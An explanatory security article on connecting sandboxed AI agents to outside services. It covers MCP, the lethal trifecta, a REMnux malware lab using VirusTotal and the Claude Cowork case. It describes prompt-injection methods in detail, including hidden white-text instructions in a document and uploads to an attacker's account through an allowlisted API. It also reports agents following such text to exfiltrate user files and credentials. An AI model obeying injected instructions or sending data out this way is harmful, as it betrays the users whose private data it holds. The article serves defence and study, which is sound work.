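# Security risks of connecting isolated AI agents to outside data services, model providers and tool servers

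## What isolation protects and what an outbound connection adds

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Developers often build and test an agent in isolation, where it can reach only listed files, programs and network addresses, or no network at all. Once it passes its tests, they give it outbound connections (also called egress), which let its environment send network requests to outside systems. Many agents need these connections to be useful. But the connections also let private data out and text from strangers in, and they often add software that someone else wrote and will keep changing. The earlier tests cover little of this because none of it was present when they were run.

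### The agent loop in isolation

In an invented example, a company's security team gets more suspicious files than it can examine, such as attachments that employees report and downloads that a virus scanner flags. The team builds an agent to sort each file as harmless, malicious or in need of a human analyst. The agent's program sends a language model a block of text, called the context, that contains the task, a list of tools and the name of a new file. The model replies with a tool call, such as a request to extract the readable text from the file. The program runs the tool, appends the output to the context and sends it all back to the model, which picks the next step, such as unpacking an archive or comparing the file with known malware. This repeats until the model returns a verdict instead of another tool call. The context grows with each step and holds the file's contents alongside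 the team's instructions.

At this stage the team runs everything on one machine with the network switched off, including a small language model that fits on that machine. The operating system or a virtual machine has to provide the isolation, because the agent's own program cannot. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states that a harness, the software layer that joins a model to its instructions, tools and execution environment, does not inherently isolate anything. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that the agent's program can inspect a tool call before running it, but once the tool starts a process of its own, the program can no longer see or control what that process does. Operating-system controls work at a lower level and cover every process, including those started by tools.

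NVIDIA treats network controls as mandatory. If an agent cannot reach arbitrary sites, an attacker cannot easily use it to control the machine remotely or to exfiltrate private data, meaning send it to someone who should not have it. NVIDIA also advises limiting DNS lookups, which turn domain names into network addresses, to trusted servers, because a lookup can itself carry data out.

Isolation limits the harm from a model's bad choices but doesn't improve the choices themselves. If the triage agent misreads a file and tries to send the team's notes to an unknown address, the attempt fails. The run may still count as a pass unless somebody reads the logs.

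The team now validates the agent, which means that the agent and its tools must pass tests and reviews before anyone gives them outside connections. The team might test the agent on a few thousand labelled files and a handful of files with hostile text planted inside, and review the tools' code.

### Prompt injection

The planted text is there to test for prompt injection, where material the agent reads contains text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. A suspicious file might contain a sentence telling any AI system that examines it to report the file as clean. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that language models are useful because they follow instructions in text, but they receive text from every source as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), so they cannot reliably tell which instructions came from their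 operator.

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately. Nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate instructions from data in a language model, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" in all language models. Some vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, but Willison replies that 95% is a failing grade in web security. Attackers also have endless ways to phrase an instruction, so a clean result on the team's planted files is decent evidence about the phrasings tested but rather weak evidence about others.

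### Three connections, and how MCP works

After validation, the team opens the network. The agent can now query a reputation service, which reports what is known elsewhere about a file. This is a kind of enrichment service, meaning an outside service that adds information to a record. The team replaces the small local model with a larger hosted one, which runs on its provider's computers. It also installs an MCP server for its case-management system so that the agent can search old cases and comment on them. The team puts the necessary addresses on an allowlist, the list of destinations the environment may contact, and the environment blocks all others. The allowlist controls where requests go, but not what they contain or whether the answers are true.

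MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard through which agents find and call outside tools. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026, *MCP-38*), and products that support it include Claude, ChatGPT, Visual Studio Code and Cursor, according to the Model Context Protocol introduction. The host is the AI application, here the triage agent's program. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to the agent. The host connects to each server through a separate component called a client, so a host with five servers runs five clients. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces security policy and keeps the full conversation, and each server should receive only the information it needs.

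Servers can be local or remote. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes a local server as a process that the client starts on its own machine and exchanges messages with directly. A remote server runs on another machine, often another company's, and the client reaches it over the web. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a remote server typically serves many clients at once, while a local server typically serves one.

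The client first requests a list of tools from the server. Each entry in the list has a name, a schema for the inputs (a formal definition of the fields a call may contain) and a tool description, which is the server's explanation to the model of what the tool does and how to call it. The host places these entries in the model's context. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the server a call with the arguments that the model wrote, and the server returns a result, which is also added to the context. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a result to contain text, images, audio or links to further material, and it allows a server to respond to a call by requesting more input before finishing the job. Shen and colleagues stress that the model decides whether and when to use a tool based on its description, which is free text that the protocol does not validate.

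The specification recommends that clients show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, to prevent exfiltration, and validate results before the model sees them. It also recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call. But these are "should" clauses, which an implementer may have reasons to skip. For example, when an agent works through files overnight, no one is likely to be there to review its calls.

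### What each connection adds

A new connection introduces up to three things that the offline tests never covered: requests that carry data out, responses that enter the model's context, and connector code that runs with the agent's permissions.

The amount of data that leaves in a request varies widely. A reputation lookup may contain only a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, or it may contain the file itself. The hosted model receives far more because it needs the context to do its work. OpenAI notes that prompts, retrieved material and tool results may all go to the model provider. For the triage agent, that includes any text it has extracted from a file, and some of the files that a virus scanner flags will be harmless but confidential, such as payroll spreadsheets. Some organisations also use an LLM API router, an intermediary that forwards an agent's requests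 to one or more model providers and returns their answers. The router's operator then handles the same material. The MCP server receives only the arguments of each call, but the model writes those arguments and can copy anything in its context into them.

Responses bring outside text back to the agent. A reputation report may include remarks by other users of the service, and old cases contain emails from outsiders. A poisoned response is an answer from an outside service that someone has falsified or that contains a prompt injection. OpenAI advises teams to treat tool responses as untrusted because they can shape an agent's behaviour as directly as the user's own instructions. Format checks offer limited protection. An MCP server can declare a schema for its results, and a client that validates against it will reject a paragraph of prose where a number belongs, but it will accept any comment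 in a field meant for comments. The hosted model's response poses a separate risk because it contains the agent's next action, and anyone who can alter the response can change that action without having to trick the model.

An outbound connection also needs connector code, the software that talks to the outside service. For the reputation service, this could be a few lines that the team wrote itself (and could have reviewed offline) or a package from a public repository. A local MCP server is a whole program that users download and run on the client's own machine. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that an attacker who gets in through such a server can run any command with the client's privileges. The team's isolation may not cover the server. NVIDIA observes that many agent products isolate only their command-line tools and start local MCP servers outside the barrier.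 With a remote server, most of the code runs elsewhere, so it cannot touch the team's machine, but the team cannot inspect it either. The risk that comes from code or services that others make and update is called supply-chain exposure.

### The gap between check and use

In a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, a program checks something that then changes before the program uses it. The Model Context Protocol security guidance gives an example that takes a fraction of a second. A client looks up the address behind a domain name and finds it harmless, but before the client sends its request, the domain's owner points the name at an address inside the client's own network. The guidance suggests keeping the address from the check and using it for the request.

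An agent that passes its tests in March and calls an outside service in September has the same problem over a longer period. The tests covered one version of the service and its connector, under one owner, and one set of answers. The outside party can change all of these between March and September.

With a local Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a new version arrives as a package update, which the team can refuse by pinning the version, but a remote server can change without any update on the team's side. The MCP specification allows a server's list of tools to change and recommends that servers announce changes, but only to clients that have subscribed to such announcements. The list may also depend on the client's credentials, so a team that tested with a restricted account could meet extra tools in production. Shen and colleagues point out that MCP has no mandatory cryptographic check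 of who runs a server or whether its content is intact, and that trust depends on a web address or a file path. In a rug pull, an owner deliberately abuses this gap by offering a tool or package that behaves well, then changing it to do harm once someone has approved it.

A change of ownership can be even harder to notice. A company may sell a product, a volunteer may hand a package over to a stranger, or someone may buy a domain after its registration lapses, and the allowlist entry stays the same. A team also learns little about the owner from a registry listing. When Errico and colleagues looked at the MCP registry in 2025, admission required proof of control over a code repository or a domain, but not a code review or malware scan.

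An outside service's answers change by design. A reputation service, for example, is useful because its report on a file can change from one week to the next. Offline, the team could only have tested the agent with recorded or made-up reports, most of them presumably written by people who weren't trying to attack it.

Companies already manage software that depends on outside services whose answers change. According to Errico and colleagues, agents differ because they break an assumption behind code review. Conventional source code fixes the possible paths through a program before release, so a reviewer can follow them. An odd answer from a weather service may crash such a program, but it will not give the program new things to do unless the program has a conventional injection flaw. Nobody can determine an agent's sequence of tool calls in advance, because the sequence depends on the data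 it meets along the way. A new answer can therefore produce new behaviour from unchanged code.

The obvious remedy is to check again. OpenAI classes a "changing integration" as a form of supply-chain compromise and recommends reviewing new capabilities and updates. That is sound advice for versioned software, but with a remote service the team has to notice the change first. NVIDIA recommends that a person approve each action that breaks the isolation rules, with no stored approvals, because one legitimate approval can enable later abuse. It also acknowledges that people who see many such prompts start approving them without reading them.

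### The lethal trifecta

A prompt injection can lead to exfiltration only if the agent meets all three conditions of what Willison named the "lethal trifecta": it has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. When all three hold, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content, and a model that follows it will fetch the private data and send it out.

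The triage agent met two of the conditions before it had any connections. Suspicious files are untrusted content almost by definition, and the files and the team's notes include private data. All it lacked was a way to send. An injection that succeeded in the offline tests could spoil a verdict and do little else, so the team had no occasion to see what else the model might have done. Each connection then supplies something:

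| Connection | Private data | Untrusted content | A way to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (offline) | Submitted files, the team's notes | Text inside the files | None |
| Reputation service | The team's access key | Reports and remarks by strangers | Lookups, and uploads if the service takes them |
| Hosted model | The team's access key | Answers that someone has altered on the way | The context, on every turn of the loop |
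| MCP server for cases | Old cases | Tool descriptions, tool responses, outsiders' emails | Call arguments, comments on cases |

An outbound channel is useful to an attacker only if the attacker can read what arrives. A lookup sent to an honest reputation service discloses data to that service, which may be bad enough, but if the data stays there, whoever wrote the malicious file gets nothing. It is hard to list every channel an attacker could use. Willison's examples include API calls, image loads, and links that the user clicks.

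The case-management server meets all three conditions by itself if outsiders can read the comments. Willison cites a real exploit of this kind against GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code repositories, and publish proposed code changes. The conditions can also come from separate systems. Errico and colleagues describe an agent that picks up an instruction in one system, fetches data from another and sends it out through a third, and they conclude that network isolation gives limited protection once an agent talks to several MCP servers. Each permission may look reasonable when granted. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, notes more generally that a combination of authorised actions can harm agents, or cause harm through them, even when no single action is at fault.

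According to lecture slides from UT Austin, the task often fixes one of the conditions. The triage agent has to read untrusted files, so the team must either keep secrets out of its reach or close the network. Under Meta's Rule of Two, an agent should meet at most two of the conditions within one session, and an agent that needs all of them should not run without supervision. Meta also widens the condition about sending data to include any change of state. That seems right for triage, where an injected instruction to close a case as harmless does damage without sending any data out.

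Meta allows an agent's access to change within a session. For example, the agent can use the internet first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The triage agent could query the reputation service and go offline before it searches old cases, but its model is now hosted. The agent must connect to the model on every turn, so it can never go completely offline.

The theft described so far passes through the model. Malicious connector code can steal data without it. A local MCP server running with the agent's permissions can read files and send them out itself, and nothing has to appear in the model's context. Errico and colleagues distinguish these supply-chain attackers from those who inject content, and list the ability to execute code as one difference. A team that has removed one of the three conditions from the agent still has to limit which files and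 network addresses the connector's process can reach.

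## A malware-analysis lab that opens to VirusTotal and a model provider

Malware analysts had to weigh isolation against connection long before they used AI agents. They often run a suspicious program to learn what it does, so they work in a lab they are willing to infect, typically a few virtual machines on their own network. By default, VMware still lets the physical computer exchange data with machines on such a network. In *VMware Network Isolation for Malware Analysis*, Zeltser recommends cutting that link too.

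Lenny Zeltser also created REMnux, a Linux toolkit for malware analysis, and built an MCP server that lets agents use it. This setup resembles the invented triage agent. An analyst asks what a file does, and the agent plans an investigation, chooses among more than 200 tools and interprets their output. Zeltser explains in *Using AI Agents to Analyze Malware on REMnux* that the server also supplies some of an experienced analyst's knowledge. For example, when a tool flags a function that most Windows programs use, the server gives the model a reminder that harmless programs use it too. The tools can do most of the analysis offline, but the language model usually runs on someone else's computers.

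### Where the agent runs and what leaves the lab

In the simplest setup, the agent and the MCP server both run on REMnux. Their messages to each other stay inside the lab, but according to REMnux, the lab needs internet access unless the model is also local. REMnux suggests network rules that let the lab contact only the model provider.

An analyst can instead keep the agent on a workstation and let it connect to the lab, which then needs no internet access. The MCP server can run on the workstation and send commands through Docker (software that runs isolated containers) or SSH (a protocol for remote login), or it can run inside the lab and accept HTTP requests authenticated with a secret token.

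Keeping the lab offline helps to contain the malware, because a sample that runs there cannot contact its author. It does not protect confidentiality, because the workstation sends the provider the same text that the lab would have sent. Zeltser says the sample stays on REMnux, while extracted strings, summaries and indicators of compromise (traces such as addresses and file hashes) go to the provider. Portland State University's *Using the REMnux MCP Server with Claude Code* also tells students that only text is sent. This distinction matters for a compiled program, but in a contract or a payroll spreadsheet the text is the confidential part. According to the server's documentation, reproduced in TypingMind's *REMnux MCP Server*, the server truncates a command's output at 100 KB, so a short document can reach the provider in full after one tool call.

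| Placement | Network the lab needs | What reaches the model provider | What a manipulated agent could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and server in the lab, hosted model | Internet access, ideally to the provider only | Prompts and tool output | The lab, and any address the network rules allow |
| Agent and server on the workstation, hosted model | A Docker or SSH link to the workstation | Prompts and tool output | The lab, and files on the workstation |
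| Agent on the workstation, server in the lab, hosted model | An HTTP link to the workstation | Prompts and tool output | The lab, and whatever the agent's other tools can reach |
| Agent, server and model in the lab | None | Nothing | The lab |

### What the connections are worth

A local model keeps all of this text in the lab, but the analysis may be slower and worse. Cisco Talos, a security research group, gave a hosted model and a local one the same three assignments on an old IcedID malware sample with about 37 functions. The hosted model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, took 33 minutes and cost $17.24 in total. The local model, Devstral, ran on a desktop computer with a 16 GB graphics card and took 87 minutes. Talos had to restart it several times on the last assignment because it kept stopping after about a dozen functions. Talos suspects that the context exceeded its limit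 and the software cut off part of the instructions.

Both models named the functions much as human analysts had. The hosted model worked more thoroughly, with 519 recorded tasks to the local model's 159, and explained the code better. The comparison used a single malware sample, and published analyses of it may have been in both models' training data. Both models are now old, so the gap may have changed, but a local model still has to fit on hardware the team can afford.

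Even an excellent offline model has only the file and the reference material the team has stored, so it can't tell whether another company encountered the same file last week. Google's VirusTotal can often show this, because it checks files with dozens of antivirus products and keeps the results. Its reports list the products that flagged a file and can include an AI-written explanation of the code. VirusTotal (2026) argues that an agent should have this information when it decides what to do with a file, rather than a human getting it afterwards. For well-known malware, one lookup may replace most of the investigation.

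The benefit is smaller for new malware. Changing one byte of a file changes its hash, so a lookup for a slightly altered copy finds nothing. VirusTotal warns that a missing report or a report with no detections does not show that a file is safe. Verdicts can also bias the analysis. Talos avoided telling its models that the sample was malicious, because a model that was told this treated every function as malicious. A report that a file has a bad reputation might well have the same effect. The REMnux server comes with guidance for agents to treat outside reports as leads rather than verdicts.

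### Disclosure without an attacker

Private data can leave the lab without an attack. Zeltser notes that samples may contain sensitive information from victims, and Talos warns that sending details of a file to a hosted model could break confidentiality rules set by an employer or customer. The REMnux project advises analysts to choose a provider they trust and to avoid default or free models that might train on their data. But the agent that comes with REMnux has a default model so that newcomers can experiment immediately, and an analyst who goes straight from experimenting to a real case may never choose a provider.

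VirusTotal's purpose is to share what users submit. Under its *Historic Terms of Service* (2021), partners received each submitted file immediately, and the submitter granted an irrevocable licence to use and distribute it. VirusTotal told users to upload only files they wished to share publicly. The company has since replaced those terms, but under its current rules for agents, standard submissions still go to the security community and partners and "are not confidential".

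Keio University (2021) warned its members that paying VirusTotal customers can download submitted files, including confidential documents. ThreatDown's *Why you shouldn’t automate your VirusTotal uploads* describes organisations that uploaded such documents automatically, apparently without realising that about 70 security vendors and all of VirusTotal's premium customers could get them. Its author searched VirusTotal for "invoice.pdf" and got about 17,680 results. That count is a poor measure of leaked invoices because criminals often give malicious attachments the same name. The restricted documents that the author also describes are stronger evidence of leaks.

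According to an undated CDRinfo report, VirusTotal said it screens customers, cuts off those who abuse the data and removes files uploaded by mistake. The submitter has to request removal through VirusTotal's contact form, and removal does not delete copies that customers have already downloaded. Organisations that need a private analysis can use Private Scanning, which shows the results only to the organisation that submitted the file, according to Google Cloud Community's *Google Threat Intelligence*.

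### Looking up a hash and uploading a file

A hash lookup reveals much less than an upload. The agent computes the hash on its own machine and sends only that, and nobody can reconstruct an ordinary file from it. VirusTotal sees which agent asked about which hash, and can identify the file if it already has a copy. Otherwise, the hash reveals little unless someone later submits the file or guesses its exact contents.

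Uploading a file to VirusTotal gives the company a full copy, which its partners and paying customers can also obtain. According to VirusTotal's *Historic Privacy Policy*, the company also collected information about each submission and showed the community a disguised identifier for the submitter, which helped researchers spot patterns across uploads. An upload can also warn an attacker. Someone who wrote malware for a single target can periodically look up its hash, and a new report suggests that the target has found the malware.

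The REMnux server's developers added guidance telling agents to look up the hash first and consider what each service will disclose, because an agent left to improvise might upload a confidential sample to a public scanner. VirusTotal's *VTAI*, an instruction file for agents that was online in May 2026, told them to upload any new sample and include what they knew about it, such as where it came from. VirusTotal now tells agents to upload only when the user explicitly asks, and adds that an unfamiliar file or a missing report is not permission. A team that tested its agent with the May instructions would have tested nearly the opposite of the current policy.

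The new rule is safer, but it is still an instruction that a model has to follow. VirusTotal's submission tools do not require confirmation for each call, so the agent's own program has to provide any such check. Two community plugins that VirusTotal described in April enforce some limits in code. VT-sentinel, for the OpenClaw agent, requires consent before it uploads PDFs and Office documents, and by default it sends only hashes of the agent's instruction files. The plugin for the Hermes agent never automatically uploads scripts or plain text, but it does so for compiled programs. That default suits someone who downloads software from the internet better than a company that compiles its own unreleased products.

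### How much data the quota lets out

VirusTotal's free quota limits how much data an agent could leak through lookups. Each agent identity gets 60 queries a minute and 1,000 per UTC day. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The hash is normally computed from a file, but a manipulated agent could send 32 bytes of private data in its place. VirusTotal would find no matching file but would still count the query toward the quota.

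The most that hash lookups could carry in a day is therefore

1,000 lookups × 32 bytes = 32,000 bytes.

That is roughly 5,000 words of English, which the agent would use up in about 17 minutes at full speed. It is too little for a customer database but more than enough for passwords, and a 256-bit encryption key fits into one lookup. VirusTotal's *Public vs Premium API* gives a smaller limit of 500 requests a day for the ordinary free service, which would halve the figure.

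Only VirusTotal and anyone with access to its query records could read the lookups, so a criminal who planted the instruction in a sample normally couldn't see them. For most teams, the concern with lookups is therefore what VirusTotal itself learns.

An agent may upload 500 new files a day to VirusTotal without using its query quota. Each file can be up to 24 million bytes if the agent sends it inside a request, or 32 million if a local MCP server reads it from disk. The agent could therefore upload 12 or 16 billion bytes a day, and the larger figure is 500,000 times what the hash lookups could carry. Uploads also have a different audience, because a criminal with a paid account, or with a friend at a partner company, might be able to retrieve the files.

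The 32,000-byte figure covers only hash lookups. Agents can also look up domain names and web addresses, which can be longer than 32 bytes. Submitting a web address for a scan may be worse, because a scanner usually has to visit the address, and whoever runs the site then sees the request. The quota also applies to each identity separately. VirusTotal forbids agents to create extra identities to get around it, but the rule doesn't technically prevent them from doing so. An allowlist can't allow lookups while blocking uploads, since both go to the same host. Separating them requires a proxy that restricts methods and paths, or a similar control.

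The agent sends command results to the hosted model as part of its normal work, and a single 100 KB result contains about three times as much data as a day of hash lookups.

### Samples as hostile input

The samples in a REMnux lab can contain prompt injections, as can the triage agent's suspicious files. A filename can also mislead the model without containing an instruction, for example by naming the wrong malware family, so the REMnux server tells agents to treat such names as unverified.

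When an agent connects, the server also sends it an instruction to treat all tool output as untrusted. REMnux's developers call this an extra layer, not a reliable boundary. They chose not to filter the output because an analyst needs to see exactly what the attacker put in the file. The server blocks a few destructive commands, such as formatting the disk, but allows the agent to download programs and run them as administrator. The developers consider the real protection to be the container or virtual machine, which the analyst can throw away after the investigation.

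This setup protects the analyst's computer much better than it protects the data in the lab. If the lab has open internet access, a manipulated agent can send the case files to any address before the analyst deletes the machine. Allowing traffic only to the model provider, as REMnux suggests, removes most of those destinations.

Putting the agent on the workstation keeps the lab closed but leaves the agent outside the container. REMnux acknowledges a small chance that malicious tool output could influence the agent. When the MCP server also runs on the workstation, its tool for copying samples into the lab can read any file that the analyst's account can read, including login keys. The analyst can limit the tool to one folder, but this setting is off by default.

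A flaw in an earlier version of the server's own code also exposed Windows workstations to the lab. When the agent downloaded a file from the lab, a specially crafted filename could run a command on the workstation. The developers had quoted filenames in a way that Windows' command interpreter ignores. According to the documentation on TypingMind, they fixed the flaw by passing filenames directly to Docker, so that no command interpreter on the workstation reads them.

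## Claude Cowork and the approved API that could carry files out

Even if a lab lets its agent contact only the model provider, that connection can still carry data to an attacker. Researchers demonstrated this in January 2026 with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which ran code in a virtual machine that blocked most of the internet. The machine allowed connections to Anthropic's servers, so the researchers' attack sent a user's files there, to an account that the attacker controlled.

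### The virtual machine and its allowlist

Anthropic launched Cowork on 12 January 2026, according to Willison. A user connects a folder and asks for, say, a summary of its documents. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, explains why Cowork needed stronger isolation than Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. Claude Code originally prompted users to approve risky commands, which programmers can usually read. Most office workers can't, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their judgement.

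The virtual machine had its own operating system and files. The agent inside it could see only the connected folder and a settings folder on the user's computer, and the user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. A proxy, a program that relays network traffic, checked the destination of each request against an allowlist.

The list included api.anthropic.com, the address programs use to reach Anthropic's models. In the original design, the agent's loop ran inside the virtual machine, so blocking that address would have cut the agent off from its model.

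### The demonstration

Two days after the launch, the security company PromptArmor described an attack in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. The victim connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property records, including appraisals and loan estimates, and uploads a Word document of the kind people share on forums. The document looks like a "skill", a reusable set of instructions for Claude, but the attacker has hidden a prompt injection in it as tiny white text on a white background.

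The victim then asks Cowork to analyse the folder using the skill. Claude reads the hidden text and follows it. It uploads the largest file it can find to Anthropic's Files API, which stores documents for later use with Claude. The upload uses an access key that the attacker put in the hidden text, so the file goes to the attacker's account, where the attacker can question Claude about it. In the demonstration, the file contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. Cowork did not ask the victim to approve any of the steps.

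PromptArmor notes that an ordinary document or a web page would have worked as well as a skill.

PromptArmor ran this attack against Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model at the time. The attack also succeeded against Opus 4.5, which The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* says was then the company's most capable model. In the Opus test, however, a developer building an AI tool uploaded a malicious integration guide, and the agent sent out customer records. Because the user, document and data all differed, the two tests don't measure how much harder Opus was to manipulate.

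PromptArmor did not publish a success rate over many trials. Its results prove that the path existed and that both models could be led down it, but not how often an attacker would succeed. Anthropic has published a rate for a later model, Opus 4.7, on a general benchmark of prompt injection. Attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. If the single-attempt rate held for a hostile document that 1,000 people gave to their agents, the attacker could expect about

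1,000 × 0.001 = 1 success.

That may be enough for an attacker who doesn't care whose files they steal. But the benchmark did not test Cowork, so this is only a rough indication.

PromptArmor staged both attacks itself, and neither it nor Anthropic reported that anyone had used the method to steal a real user's files. This is only slightly reassuring, because such a theft is hard to notice. Anthropic acknowledges that once injected text has led an agent to exfiltrate data, the log contains only a successful, authorised API call. The virtual machine also kept out the security software that companies install on employees' computers, so administrators could collect event logs afterwards but couldn't monitor activity inside it in real time.

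### The right host and the wrong account

All of Anthropic's API customers send requests to the same host, and the access key in each request determines which customer's account it applies to. Cowork's proxy checked the host but not the key, so it treated an upload to a stranger's account like any other request to Anthropic.

A simple filter can't add the missing key check, because web traffic is normally encrypted. It can read the hostname, but the API key and the file are inside the encrypted request. A proxy has to decrypt each request before it can check the key.

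Anthropic's servers couldn't recognize the attack either, because the attacker's key was valid and the upload looked like a customer storing their own file. According to Anthropic, its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other program. Only the virtual machine can identify which requests started there.

"The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic writes. Cowork needed the API host for model calls, but approving that host also allowed file uploads to any account. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", which gives the agent every function the host offers.

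Anthropic's second lesson from the case is to be wary of custom components. The virtual machine and the other widely used security software held, but the proxy that Anthropic had written itself failed. InfoQ (2026) instead describes the case as exposing a limitation of domain allowlists. InfoQ's explanation seems better here, because the proxy correctly applied its rule, and a mature product with the same rule would have let the same files through.

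This also explains how such a system could pass its tests. A tester inside the virtual machine might try a forbidden website, see the proxy block it, and then confirm that the model still answers. Both results would be correct, but they would miss the flaw. To find it, the tester has to send a harmless file using the key of a second Anthropic account and check whether the file arrives in that account. This test only works online, and a team that sees the allowlist as a list of safe places has little reason to try it.

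Allowlists stop simpler thefts. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repeats. It had little reason to refuse because the instruction came from its own user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outbound connections would work in such a case. An allowlist would have blocked that address, but it could not block an upload to Anthropic.

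### Rehberger's earlier report

Anthropic knew before it launched Cowork that files could leave through its approved API. Security researcher Johann Rehberger described the problem in October 2025 in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. Anthropic had recently let Claude's chat product make network requests from the sandbox where it runs code. The default setting was "package managers only", which is supposed to let Claude install software libraries and do little else. Rehberger found api.anthropic.com at the top of the list of approved hosts.

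In his demonstration, a user asks Claude to summarise a document that contains a prompt injection. Claude retrieves the user's latest conversation through its memory feature, saves it as a file and uploads it to the attacker's account. An attacker could take several files this way. Each could be up to 30 MB, more than 900 times the data that a day of VirusTotal hash lookups could carry.

The attack worked on the first try. Claude then refused it for some time, partly because a visible access key in the document looked suspicious, until Rehberger found a version that worked.

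Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October through HackerOne, a service that handles vulnerability reports for companies. Anthropic closed the report within about an hour as out of scope, saying it concerned model safety. Rehberger argued that it was a security problem, because the default network setting allowed an attacker to steal private data. On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that reports of this kind were in scope and blamed the closure on a mistake in its process. SecurityWeek, which also covered the reversal in *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, asked Anthropic whether it planned a mitigation.

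Rehberger had already proposed a fix in which the sandbox would allow Claude to communicate only with the logged-in user's account. But eleven weeks after his report, Anthropic launched Cowork with the same gap. PromptArmor said it published because Anthropic had not fixed the gap and had chosen to leave precautions to users.

### What Anthropic asked users to do

Anthropic responded in 2025 that it knew of the risk and that users should watch Claude and interrupt it if they saw anything suspicious, Techzine reported. It gave similar advice for Cowork in early 2026, telling users not to give Cowork access to sensitive files such as financial documents and to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". It added that users shouldn't expect to check every command but should look for unexpected patterns, such as Claude opening files they hadn't mentioned.

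Willison said it was unfair to ask this of people who don't program. PromptArmor agreed, and pointed out that Anthropic was encouraging people to organise their desktops with Cowork while telling them to keep sensitive files away from it. The Decoder went further, claiming that ordinary people cannot defend themselves against these attacks.

That goes slightly too far, because a file that the user never connects can't leave through Cowork. But watching the agent would have helped very little in PromptArmor's demonstration. The victim had asked Claude to read the folder, so it wasn't odd for Claude to open the files. Anyone who expanded the upload command could see it, but it pointed to Anthropic's own address. The clearest sign of theft was that the access key belonged to someone else, which even a programmer might miss.

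Anthropic's own figures support the objection. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic noticed the same loss of attention that NVIDIA describes. In its May account, Anthropic accepts that non-technical workers shouldn't be expected to judge commands, which was why it used a virtual machine. Its early advice therefore asked users to catch what the virtual machine missed.

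### The fix and its reach

TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported on 16 January that Anthropic planned to change the virtual machine and how it interacts with the API. By the end of May, Anthropic had described a finished fix but had not said when it took effect.

A new proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts all traffic to Anthropic's API. Each virtual machine receives its own temporary session token, and the proxy passes only requests that carry it. If an injected instruction supplies the attacker's key, the proxy rejects the request. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere, which might have let data out by another route.

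This fix is close to what Rehberger proposed in October, and it checks what the first proxy did not. Anthropic notes that if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine's operating system, only the isolation mechanisms outside that system would survive. The new proxy runs inside it, so it presumably would not. PromptArmor's attack didn't need that much control, so the fix should stop it.

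Anthropic described a fix for Cowork, but data could leave ordinary chat by the same route. In March, Luz (2026) used it in *Claudy Day* to take information from a user's past conversations. The victim clicked a search advertisement that displayed a genuine claude.com address and led to a chat with a prompt already filled in. Part of the prompt, which Claude could read but the user couldn't see, contained the attacker's key and instructions to search the conversation history and upload the results. The attack needed no MCP servers or other integrations. Luz reported that Anthropic had fixed the hidden-prompt flaw and was still addressing the remaining issues.

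Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, a help page for the chat product, still lists api.anthropic.com among the approved hosts and warns that attackers can trick Claude into leaking data. Listing the host doesn't prove that the gap remains, because a separate account check would not appear in a list of hosts.

Customers can also turn off network access for the code Claude runs. Access is on by default for individual plans and off by default for new Enterprise organisations. Anthropic describes the Team plan default as both on and off on the same page, so Team account owners should check the setting. Turning access off stops code in the sandbox from sending anything out, but MCP servers the user has connected can still communicate.

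Cowork has a similar exception. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* explains that the network settings do not cover web search, web fetching or MCP servers. The Cloud Security Alliance calls this exception "documented but easy to miss". Anthropic does limit web fetching to search results and addresses the user has shared, which makes it harder to send data to a site the attacker chooses.

Anthropic has also changed Cowork's design since January. It first moved the agent's loop out of the virtual machine, leaving only code execution inside. From 6 October 2026, new tasks on individual plans run on Anthropic's servers instead of the user's computer. This further separates the agent's code from the user's machine, but Anthropic cautions that isolation "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does".

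### Other approved hosts that accept data from anyone

Rehberger suspected that other hosts on the "package managers only" list would allow similar attacks. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) describes how several commonly approved services could let data out. They all accept material from any customer, or from anyone who opens a free account. Each request identifies the recipient, but usually in a part that an allowlist of hosts doesn't check.

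| Approved destination | Why teams approve it | How an attacker could receive data | What identifies the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | The agent needs its model | An upload to the attacker's account | The access key |
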